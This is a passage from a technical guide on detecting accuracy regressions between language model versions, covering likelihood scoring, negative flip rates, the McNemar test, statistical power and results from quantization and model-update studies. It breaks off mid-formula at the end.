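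The options in these benchmarks are mostly a few words long, so the scores don't measure whether a model can write a coherent report or a working program. They don't measure tool use either, because the model can't call a calculator or search engine and read the result. Testing these abilities requires letting the model act and then evaluating what it produced, for instance by running its code.

### Where likelihood scoring is still the practical choice

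These limits matter most for instruction-tuned models that people use through conversation. For base models, there is less reason to treat written replies as the true measure. Bondielli and colleagues also found that small models often did much worse when they had to write an answer than when the researchers ranked statements by likelihood.

The method is also well suited to comparing near-identical copies, such as a model and its quantized version. Clues in the HellaSwag endings help both copies, and both are likely to prefer the same opening phrases. These influences can distort both accuracies, but much of the distortion should cancel in the difference between them. This is an assumption, and reading a few written replies from each version is a quick way to check it.

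Extracting the chosen option from a written answer can also introduce errors, which likelihood scoring avoids. Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder, a language model trained to do this extraction, on 1,000 replies they had built so that the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another. The larger version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer.

Low cost is a weaker reason to choose likelihood scoring than it used to be. Chandak and colleagues found that having a model answer freely and a second model check the answer cost no more than having it answer the multiple-choice version in writing. Likelihood scoring needs far less computation than either, so it is still attractive for testing hundreds of checkpoints. For a single important release, a developer can usually run both likelihood scoring and a free-answer test. The free-answer test needs suitable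 questions, however, and more than half of the questions in the two benchmarks Chandak and colleagues examined were too vague without their options or had several correct answers.

For hosted models, the choice also depends on access to token probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* reports no access to them for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the public interfaces it used. Access may differ for other models or interfaces, so a tester has to check the provider's current documentation for the exact model.

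If an interface returns only the few most probable next tokens, a tester can still use lettered scoring whenever all the option letters are among them. Cloze scoring requires an interface that returns the probability of each token in a text the tester supplies.

A provider can also end access to a model between two tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that OpenAI switched off its interfaces to text-davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct after they had finished their experiments. An item-level log is therefore especially valuable for hosted models.

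## What counts as a regression: lost items, gained items and the net change

A tester with item-level logs from both versions can sort the questions into four groups by whether each version answered correctly. The counts show how many newly wrong and newly right answers make up a change in accuracy.

### The two-by-two table

On an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, the old version gets 700 right. The new version gets 60 of those wrong but gets 70 right that the old version missed.

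| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Total | 710 | 290 | 1,000 |

The 60 lost items are negative flips and the 70 gained items are positive flips. Testers use these counts to calculate several measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net change in accuracy | (70 − 60) ÷ 1,000 | +1.0 point |
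| Flip rate | (70 + 60) ÷ 1,000 | 13.0% |
| Negative flip rate | 60 ÷ 700 | 8.6% |
| Share of the new version's errors that are negative flips | 60 ÷ 290 | 20.7% |

Accuracy rises by one point, but the new version fails on about one in twelve of the questions that the old one answered correctly. Given only the two accuracies, the number of lost items could be anywhere from 0 to 290, because the old version could have correctly answered all 290 questions that the new version got wrong.

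Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, a study of quantized models, separate the number of flips from their direction. If V is the number of flips, f the share of them that are gains and N the number of items, then

net change = V · (2f − 1) ÷ N.

In the example, V is 130 and f is 70 ÷ 130, or about 0.54, so the net change is 10 ÷ 1,000. If exactly half the flips are gains, the net change is zero however many items flip.

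The new version may choose a different wrong option on some of the 230 items that both versions get wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) leaves these changes out of its flip counts for compressed models. Including them would have raised the counts by 19% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) argues for counting them, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake and won't expect a new one.

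### Who needs which number

A developer choosing a model for a new product mainly needs the net change, because nobody depends on the old version's answers yet. The negative flip rate matters more to a company that already has users. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photo software that starts mislabelling old pictures after an update. The owner notices each new mistake, even if the total number of mistakes has fallen. An update may also break other software that processes the model's output.

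The flip rate is most relevant to compressed copies of a model. Dutta and colleagues argue that a quantized model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, so gains and losses both count as departures from it. Researchers disagree about whether a high flip rate also means lower quality.

Knowledge tests give another reason to look at losses separately. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that a model that forgets one US president doesn't make up for it by recalling another.

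Losses can also be concentrated in one subject without lowering overall accuracy, so the tester should make a separate two-by-two table for each subject that matters, preferably choosing the subjects before seeing the results. With 57 subjects, as in MMLU, accuracy will probably fall in a few by chance.

When Harmon and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with their base models, losses were highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics showed substantial gains. They attribute the gains mostly to the tuned models making better use of knowledge already present in the base models.

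### From image classifiers to language models

In software engineering, a regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. Yan and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers and introduced the negative flip rate, the share of test images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of these differences were losses, replacing one copy with the other would lose 5.2% of the images without changing accuracy. Even an update from AlexNet, an early network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 lost 3% of the images.

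*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports the same in language tasks. Xie, Lai and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. When they fine-tuned it again and changed only the random seed, the new model lost between 2.3% and 4.2% of all items on the four tasks in their main comparison. Switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy on the question-pair task by 0.35 percentage points but lost 2.82% of the items, eight times the net gain.

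If a developer adds new training data and the new version loses 4% of the items, the data may not be the cause, because retraining on the old data with a different random seed could have lost as many. Developers can rarely afford to retrain a large model from scratch to check this, but they can usually afford to repeat a short fine-tuning run with another seed.

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) studies tasks whose output is a structure, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence. In those tasks, up to about 30% of the new version's errors were negative flips, compared with 20.7% in the invented example.

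Echterhoff and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of several small models on the same task and counted the negative flips between versions under likelihood scoring. The first two rows of the table are for HellaSwag and the last is for PIQA.

| Update | Accuracy, old → new (%) | Lost (% of all items) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | 72.74 → 72.91 | 10.27 |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 | 69.76 → 78.02 | 3.09 |
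| Vicuna 1.3 → Vicuna 1.5 | 74.70 → 75.52 | 9.90 |

For the Llama update, the gained items must come to 10.44% of the benchmark, so about one item in five switched between right and wrong, for a net change of 0.17 points. The researchers then trained the new version further, using the old version's predictions as a guide wherever the new one was wrong. For Llama, this cut the number of lost items by 41% and raised accuracy to 79.5%, which shows that many of the losses were avoidable.

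Compression can have a similar effect. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks and found that accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but flip rates reached 13.6%. One method, which stored only the weights in 8 bits and kept the rest of the computation at 16 bits, caused hardly any flips.

### Losses in recent updates of small open models

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates of open-weight, instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the multiple-choice tests, they read the scores of the option letters from a single pass through the model. The table shows their results on 3,000 items from MMLU-Pro. The numbers of gained items are calculated from the lost items and the net change, so they are approximate.

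| Update | Net change (points) | Right in old version | Lost | Gained (about) | Negative flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 428 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 | 259 | 29.1 |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 | 288 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 | 520 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 643 | 24.7 |

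Even Gemma 2, which gained 14 points, lost a quarter of the items its predecessor had answered correctly. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, negative flip rates ranged from 29.4% to 47.2%, although accuracy rose in all five updates.

These rates look much higher than the earlier ones partly because the denominator is different. Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old version got right, while Yan et al., Xie et al. and Echterhoff et al. divide by all items. As a share of all items, the Llama 3.1 update lost 9.2% of MMLU-Pro. Dividing by the old version's correct items is better for comparing benchmarks of different difficulty, because a model that gets only 30% right can't lose more than 30% of all items.

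Lucky guesses also raise the rates of lost and gained items. Harmon and colleagues propose a correction that assumes a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. A guesser is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so the number of lucky answers is the number of wrong answers divided by k − 1. With four options, the old version in the invented example has 300 ÷ 3 = 100 lucky answers. The new version gets 29% of items wrong, so it should miss about 29 of those 100, which would account for 29 of the 60 lost items. By the same reasoning, about 29 of the gained items are due to luck. Removing both groups leaves 31 losses and 41 gains, so the net change is still 10 items.

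On GPQA, no losses remain after this correction, because for each of the five updates it predicts more losses from luck than Sheng and Lu counted. The high loss rates on GPQA are therefore weak evidence of lost knowledge. But the correction can overestimate losses from luck, because it treats the two versions' guesses as independent, and related models often pick the same option when guessing. For the Llama update, it predicts 71 lost items from luck alone, but only 40 were lost in total. A quantized copy is nearly identical to the original, so the correction would probably remove many real losses.

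Sheng and Lu also tested whether a model's confidence, defined as the highest probability it gives to any option, predicts which items an update will lose. They measured this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen lost item has lower confidence than a randomly chosen item that was not lost. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Among the MMLU-Pro items that the old version got right, the figure for the new version's confidence was 0.82 to 0.85, and the figure for the old version's confidence was 0.74 to 0.84. Updates therefore mostly lose answers that the old version was already unsure about. Across all items, including those the old version got wrong, the figure for the new version's confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Confidence is also low on many questions that neither version can answer, and those can't be negative flips. Confidence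 is therefore of limited use to operators trying to spot regressions in live traffic, where nobody has checked whether the old answers were right.

The difference between the two versions' option probabilities seemed to do even better, with values of 0.94 to 1.00 on the items the old version got right. This result is close to circular, since any changed answer on those items is a loss.

### Asking the same question many times

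When a model samples its answers at random, some flips happen by chance. If both versions answer an item correctly 60% of the time and each is asked once, the chance of a negative flip (the old version is right and the new one is wrong) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, even though the new version is just as likely to answer correctly. Asking each version the same question repeatedly can distinguish these flips from real changes.

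Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted a method from clinical psychology, where researchers use the reliable change index to check whether a patient has improved by more than the imprecision of the questionnaire. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro items ten times, which gives each item a share of correct answers p. The index for an item is

RCI = (p_new − p_old) ÷ S, where S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²).

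SEM is the standard error of measurement, estimated from how closely one half of a model's ten answers agrees with the other half across the benchmark. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Llama 3 and 3.1, the SEMs were 0.058 and 0.062, so S was 0.085 and a gain of two correct answers out of ten counted as reliable.

By this measure, 21% of the items changed reliably between Llama 3 and 3.1, and 28% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, while overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 points respectively. Both newer models improved in psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 also improved in law but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in physics but got worse in law.

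The counts of "reliable" changes are less certain than that label implies. If a model's true success rate on an item is 50%, the difference in success rate between two sets of ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.22, so a change of 0.2 could easily occur by chance. Cacioli nevertheless considers the single value of S used for all items conservative. The Llama counts are also inconsistent, with 206 deteriorated items on the whole benchmark but 270 in a subset of it. Qwen's count of 254 deteriorated items was within the range Cacioli got by randomly shuffling the version labels.

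Cacioli also compared the index with a single answer per item, produced without random sampling. Of the 329 items on which the two Llama versions' single answers differed in correctness, 25% had no reliable change. The single answers also missed 42% of the 425 reliable changes, because a model's most likely answer can stay the same when it goes from answering an item correctly nine times out of ten to six times out of ten.

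Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used far more repetitions, asking three commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions 50 times each. They counted an item as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of items. When they randomly reshuffled the version labels 1,000 times, these rules almost never produced a false change.

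The table shows the two successive updates. SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge, Omni-MATH contains olympiad mathematics, and IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

| Update | Benchmark | Net change (points) | Reliably better (%) | Reliably worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Omni-MATH, hard | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
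| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH, hard | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Every row has reliable losses and gains. The 3.9-point loss on IFBench shrinks to 0.04 points if the marking program accepts small deviations in format. The larger loss is still a regression for a company whose software needs the exact format, but hardly one for a person reading the answer.

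Changes in accuracy can be misleading for subjects with few items. From GPT-5.4 to 5.5, accuracy fell by 27.5 points in military science and rose by 24 points in law, but the benchmark sample had only four military science items and six law items. Repeating each item fifty times makes the result for that item precise, but it doesn't make four items representative of military science.

Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes in 2,700 item comparisons, which included a direct comparison of GPT-5.4 with 5.6 Sol. When they kept only one randomly chosen answer per item and model, the same procedure found none, because one answer from each model can never be enough for a significant result on a single item. Of the 175 negative flips between these single answers, 87 were on items with a reliable loss, eight were on items with a reliable gain, and 80 were on items with no established change. There was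 no negative flip on 115 of the 202 items with a reliable loss. A list of negative flips from one sampled run is a reasonable place to start looking, but about half of it may be noise, and it may miss more than half of the real losses.

### Why one pass is enough, and what a flip can still hide

Likelihood scoring involves no random draw, so its flips contain no sampling noise. Suppose a model gives the letter B 55% of the probability on the four letters. A single pass gives this share exactly, while an estimate from 50 letters drawn in proportion to their probabilities would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. This applies only to answers given without reasoning. The GPT models in Xu and Wu's study reasoned before answering, so no single pass could have given the probability of their final answers.

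A repeatable flip isn't necessarily important, because the harness marks each item right or wrong at a sharp cutoff, and a small change in the probabilities can be enough to cross it. These three invented items are examples.

| Item | Old version: correct option, best wrong option | New version: correct option, best wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.41 | negative flip |
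| 2 | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.80 | negative flip |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.40 | no flip |

Items 1 and 2 count equally as losses, although the model hardly changed on item 1 and reversed its answer on item 2. Item 3 doesn't count at all, despite a large drop in the probability of the correct option.

Near ties like item 1 account for many of the flips in compressed models. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between the two most likely options for Llama 2 70B on MMLU. Answers with a small gap were the most likely to change after 4-bit quantization. The average gap was 0.76 for correct answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, so quantization changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

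Losses and gains often nearly cancel out, even though any change to a correct answer is a loss and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer on a four-option test is a gain. This is partly because wrong answers change more often than correct ones, and when they do, the new answer is correct somewhat more than a third of the time.

A tester can use the saved log-likelihoods to separate near ties from larger changes. The margin, the correct option's score minus the best wrong option's score, barely changes for item 1 but changes a lot for items 2 and 3. Sorting the items by how far their margins fell puts items 2 and 3 near the top, where the tester can check whether they share a subject or question type.

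## Testing whether a drop in accuracy is more than chance

Nearly every new version gets some items wrong that the old version got right, and vice versa, so accuracy can drop slightly even if the two versions are equally good. A statistical test measures how likely a drop at least that large would be by chance alone.

With likelihood scoring, chance comes from the selection of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, and the harness's standard error relies on the same assumption. Two versions that are equally accurate over the whole pool will usually differ a little on any one sample. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that without this assumption the difference on a benchmark is a fixed quantity and there is nothing to test. A company whose test set contains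 every question it cares about can just count how many questions the new version lost and gained.

### Why the two accuracies are not independent

A harness prints a standard error for each version's accuracy. If the two versions answer independent random samples of questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is the square root of SE_old² + SE_new². If they answer the same questions, this formula gives too large an error. An unusually hard sample lowers both accuracies and an easy one raises both, so most of that variation cancels in the difference.

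The correct error follows from the flips. Give each item a value d, which is 1 if the new version lost the item, −1 if it gained the item and 0 otherwise. With L lost items, G gained items and N items in total, the average of d is the drop in accuracy:

δ = (L − G) ÷ N.

Both 1 and −1 have a square of 1, so the average of d² is the flip rate:

f = (L + G) ÷ N.

The variance of d is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or f − δ². Dividing by N and taking the root gives the standard error of the drop:

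SE = √((f − δ²) ÷ N) ≈ √(f ÷ N).

The approximation works because δ² is tiny for small drops, for example 0.0001 for a drop of one percentage point. If the versions are equally accurate over the whole pool, the true δ is zero and only the flip rate remains.

In the earlier example, the number of correct answers fell from 620 to 610 out of 1,000. The formula for independent results gives a standard error of 2.2 points however many individual answers changed. If the new version lost 10 correct answers and gained none, the standard error should be 0.3 points. If it lost 160 and gained 150, the standard error should be 1.8 points.

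### A coin toss for every flip

Items that both versions get right, or both get wrong, contain no information about which version is better. The statistician Quinn McNemar used this fact in 1947 to build a test from the remaining items. If the two versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that n = L + G tosses would produce at least L losses:

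p = Σₖ C(n, k) ÷ 2ⁿ, with k running from L to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n flips.

For 10 losses and no gains, p is 1 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.001. For 160 losses and 150 gains, it is about 0.30. Accuracy falls by one point in both cases, but only the first is good evidence of a regression. Researchers conventionally call a p-value below 0.05 significant. The calculation assumes that the versions are equally good, so the p-value is not the probability that they are.

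Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend this exact one-sided McNemar test for detecting damage to language models. The test is "exact" because it uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, and "one-sided" because it checks only for losses. A two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, gives a p-value twice as large for the same drop.

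Many programs replace the exact coin-toss probabilities with a bell-curve approximation, which can change whether a difference counts as significant. In an example from Kotawala, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag. The two-sided p-value is 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test, so only the approximation puts it below the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence is practically the same either way, so a tester should report the p-value as well as whether it falls below the threshold.

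The calculation needs only the item-level logs. Kübler and colleagues provide a script for the LM Evaluation Harness, and *evalci* (2026) describes a library that reads the harness's output directly.

### A small loss from an 8-bit cache

Kübler and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's second Open LLM Leaderboard. One used the ordinary 16-bit set-up. The other kept the original weights but used an 8-bit format, FP8, to store the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens and to do the related computation.

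According to EleutherAI's *Leaderboard evaluations*, four of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice and two require the model to write an answer. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* specifies plain accuracy for MMLU-Pro and length-normalised accuracy for GPQA and MuSR. The counts in the table come from Kübler and colleagues' appendix, and the p-values for individual benchmarks are calculated from them.

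| Benchmark | Scoring | Items | Lost | Gained | Net change (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | likelihood | 5,761 | 250 | 234 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | likelihood | 1,192 | 25 | 25 | 0.0 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | likelihood | 12,032 | 479 | 393 | −0.7 | 0.002 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | likelihood | 756 | 16 | 20 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | written answer | 541 | 23 | 23 | 0.0 | 0.56 |
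| MATH | written answer | 5,000 | 448 | 347 | −2.0 | 0.0002 |
| All six | | 25,282 | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.8 | 0.00002 |

Overall accuracy fell by 0.79 points, from 42.43% to 41.65% (the rounded figures differ by 0.78). The share of answers that flipped between correct and incorrect was 9.03%, and 54% of these 2,283 flips were losses. If losses and gains were equally likely, chance would produce at least this many losses about once in 60,000 trials.

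The standard error of the drop is 0.19 points, so the drop is more than four standard errors. Treating the two accuracies as independent raises the standard error to 0.44 points, which makes the drop only 1.8 standard errors. A two-sided test would then give a p-value of about 0.07 and fail to detect the drop. A one-sided test would give about 0.04, which is just significant but greatly understates the evidence.

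About half of the net loss comes from MATH, which the harness does not score by likelihood. On the four likelihood-scored benchmarks, the model lost 770 items and gained 672, a drop of 0.50 points with a p-value of about 0.005. The multiple-choice results alone therefore support the same conclusion, though less strongly.

### Harmless changes, small losses and a serving fault

Kübler and colleagues made 17 such comparisons. Four were controls, with changes that should not affect the model's quality: repeating the same run, switching to another inference library, using one GPU instead of eight, and moving to an older type of GPU, the A100. The table shows the controls and six other comparisons, with p-values for all benchmarks combined.

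| Model and change | Flip rate (%) | Net change (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same run repeated | 1.3 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, other inference library | 2.8 | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| 8B, one GPU | 2.4 | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| 8B, A100 GPUs | 2.7 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, FP8 copy | 8.7 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, FP8 cache | 9.0 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6 | −1.73 | below 0.000001 |
| 70B, FP8 cache | 4.2 | −0.29 | 0.025 |
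| 70B, 8-bit integer copy | 4.2 | −0.61 | 0.00001 |
| 70B, 4-bit weights | 53.1 | −39.46 | practically 0 |

None of the controls gave a significant result, although small rounding differences caused hundreds of flips in each. In the repeated run, all 331 flips were in MATH and IFEval, where the model writes its answers, and none of the 19,741 likelihood-scored items changed. Running on one GPU flipped 1.2% of those items, and running on A100 GPUs flipped 1.5%.

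Four controls without a false alarm are only weak evidence that the test rarely raises one, since a test with a 20% false alarm rate would still pass all four about 41% of the time. Kübler and colleagues provide better evidence from simulations in which the numbers of losses and gains were equal on average. In 1,000 simulated experiments per setting, each test gave a significant result in about 5% of cases or fewer, as it should.

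The paper highlights a 0.3-point drop in Llama-3.3 70B with an FP8 cache. The evidence for this drop is weaker than its p-value of 0.025 suggests, because 17 comparisons should produce an average of about 0.4 p-values that low by chance. The evidence for the 0.6-point drop in the 8-bit integer copy of the same model is much stronger.

Accuracy fell from 57.15% to 17.70% for the 4-bit copy of the 70B model. On MMLU-Pro the copy scored 11%, barely above the chance level of 10%. Kübler and colleagues ran the same copy in another inference library, found a much smaller drop, and concluded that the serving software, vLLM, probably had a bug. The test can establish that accuracy fell, but finding the cause takes another experiment, such as running the model in a different library.

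### Whether flips are evidence of damage

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips reveal damage from compression that accuracy hides. Their evidence for this damage comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversation tasks for which GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten. The original Llama 2 70B chat model scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The researchers also read the answers of two of these copies, whose MMLU accuracy was within 1% of the original's, and found that they made mistakes and ignored instructions more often than the original did. Among the larger models, copies with more flips on MMLU tended to lose more points on MT-Bench.

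These scores are noisy, however. The 70B copy with 8-bit weights and 16-bit computation lost 0.2 points on MT-Bench, although this method causes hardly any flips. A copy of the 13B model gained 0.3 points after compression changed 9% of its correct MMLU answers and 17% of its wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues attribute the gains to noise in GPT-4's marking, but the same noise could explain some of the losses. They call their own reading of the answers subjective, and describe flips as "only a warning" that may not lead to visible damage.

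Kübler and colleagues reply that harmless changes also cause flips, so no particular number of flips indicates damage. They took two rough rules from the earlier paper. The first treats a version as damaged if accuracy falls by more than 2 points, and the second does so if at least 5% of the items flip. Neither rule detects the significant losses in the 70B model with an FP8 cache or in its 8-bit integer copy. The second rule would reject the FP8 copy of the 8B model, in which 1,095 items changed from right to wrong and 1,106 changed from wrong to right.

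The FP8 copy and the FP8 cache caused almost the same number of flips, but only the cache caused a net loss. This is a convincing reason not to use the flip rate to decide whether a version is worse. The result also weakens the claim that accuracy hides damage, because a paired test can detect losses that look negligible in a table of averages.

Still, the FP8 copy flipped 6.8% of the items on the likelihood-scored benchmarks, more than four times as many as the change of GPU did. So its answers really do differ from the original's, though there is no sign that its accuracy is lower. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in public records of 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed copy. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but 128 of those still contained flips.

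The two sides therefore measure different things, and which measure matters depends on the use. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the example of systems that reuse stored outputs and need a copy to agree exactly with the original. A developer who wants to know whether the copy has become less accurate needs the McNemar test.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a later proposal by Blagojevich and Sunderland that gives the flip rate a baseline. They count only the flips beyond those caused by changing the inference engine, restarting it or changing the batch. If the A100 run is a fair baseline, the FP8 copy's excess flip rate is 6.8 − 1.5 = 5.3 points. That would be good evidence of changed behaviour, but it is still unknown whether such balanced changes make written answers worse.

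### How many items a test needs

A test that finds no significant drop in accuracy may have had too few items to detect one. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real drop, and testers usually aim for 80%.

The required number of items follows from the standard error. At the one-sided 5% level, the observed drop must exceed 1.645 standard errors to be significant. Observed drops scatter around the true one, and 80% of them lie above the true drop minus 0.842 standard errors. The true drop must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.486 standard errors, after rounding:

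δ = 2.486 × √(f ÷ N).

Squaring both sides and solving for N gives

N = 6.18 × f ÷ δ².

To detect a one-point drop 80% of the time at a flip rate of 10%, a tester needs 6.18 × 0.10 ÷ 0.01² = 6,180 items. A half-point drop takes four times as many, about 24,700. With 1,000 items and the same flip rate, the smallest drop the test can detect 80% of the time is about 2.5 points.

A drop of a given size is harder to detect when there are more flips, because the extra losses and gains only add noise. The flip rate affects detection more than the benchmark's difficulty does. The next table combines the formula with the median flip rates in Singh's collection.

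| Benchmark | Median flip rate (%) | Items needed to detect a one-point drop | Items available |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.5 | 2,800 | 10,042 |
| GPQA | 4.8 | 3,000 | 1,192 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3 | 3,300 | 12,032 |
| MMLU | 14.0 | 8,700 | 14,042 |

GPQA is too small to reveal a one-point drop, but the other three are large enough. These rates are only a rough guide, because the median across all benchmarks was 13.7% for volunteers' copies of models from around 2023 and 4.8% for newer copies from a single vendor. A tester should preferably use the rate from an earlier comparison of similar versions.

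The exact test needs slightly more items than the formula suggests. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, it detected 76% of the losses for which the formula gives an 80% chance of detection. The bell-curve version detected 79%.

Likelihood scoring helps reduce the number of items needed. When Kübler and colleagues also ran MMLU-Pro with written answers, the FP8 cache flipped 15.5% of the items, compared with 7.2% under likelihood scoring. If the true drop is the same in both cases, the written version needs about twice as many items to detect it.

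Testers can also save computation by leaving out items unlikely to flip, since the McNemar test uses only the flips. To find such items, Kübler and colleagues had the original model answer the written MMLU-Pro questions ten times with random sampling, then removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This almost halved the benchmark but kept 89% of the flips caused by the FP8 cache and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights.

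With likelihood scoring, the old version's margins could serve the same purpose without repeated runs, because questions with wide margins rarely flip under compression. But a trimmed set doesn't give the benchmark's normal accuracy, and it may miss a fault that mainly affects questions the old version answered with wide margins.

### Combining several benchmarks

A new model version can lose a little accuracy on every benchmark or a lot on one. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results across benchmarks, each suited to a different pattern of loss.

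The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and applies the McNemar test once. Every item has the same weight, so MMLU-Pro accounts for nearly half the weight in the leaderboard suite. In simulations, this test was the most sensitive when accuracy fell equally on all benchmarks. Benchmarks with no real loss weaken it, because their chance losses and gains add noise.

The max-drop test checks for a drop in accuracy on a single benchmark. It calculates (L − G) ÷ √(L + G) for each benchmark and takes the largest value. Because one of several benchmarks will often look bad by chance, the software simulates fair coin tosses for all of them and counts how often the largest simulated value is at least as high as the observed one.

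Fisher's method combines the separate p-values p₁ to p_T of T benchmarks into

χ² = −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_T).

If no benchmark has a real loss, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom, which gives the combined p-value. Several moderately low p-values can together produce a significant result. For the 8B model with an FP8 cache, Fisher's method gives 0.0004 and the max-drop test 0.0009, so all three methods find a significant drop.

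The three tests give different results for a copy of the same model with 8-bit weights. The copy lost 577 items and gained 549, and the pooled p-value is 0.21. But on GPQA it lost 17 and gained only 4, which brings the max-drop p-value to 0.014 and Fisher's to 0.013. Kübler and colleagues count a version as significantly worse if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, so this copy meets their criterion.

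The GPQA result may well be a false alarm. The 4-bit copy is compressed much more heavily, yet it had a net loss of only 7 items there, compared with 13 for the 8-bit copy. Testing both copies on new questions of the same kind would help show whether the loss is real. Using three tests also raises the risk of a false alarm, to at most 15%, although the simulated rate was lower. A tester who is mainly worried about one pattern of damage can avoid this added risk by choosing a single test in advance.

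### Repeated tests and related questions

The more results a tester checks, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A team that checks every weekly build should therefore expect some false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For the 57 subjects of MMLU, the threshold becomes 0.0009. A subject with 10 losses and no gains has a p-value of 0.00098 and would just miss this threshold. Testing so many subjects separately can detect only severe drops in accuracy. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 two-sided comparisons roughly doubles the number of items each comparison needs.

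If a tester runs the McNemar test after every few hundred items and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm is well above 5%. Anytime-valid tests let the tester check the results at any point without raising this risk, but in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro they required about twice as many items. For likelihood scoring, fixing the items in advance and running them all is usually easier.

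The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the flips are independent. Suppose a version loses 60 items and gains 40, which gives a p-value of 0.028. But if the items belong to reading passages with four questions each, and the four always flip together, the evidence amounts to 15 lost passages and 10 gained ones, and the p-value is 0.21.

Real questions are rarely so closely tied, and Miller's clustered standard error takes account of how strongly they are related. For the drop between two versions, the tester subtracts the average drop δ from each item's d and adds up the results within each cluster, such as a passage. Squaring these sums, adding them over all clusters, taking the square root and dividing by N gives

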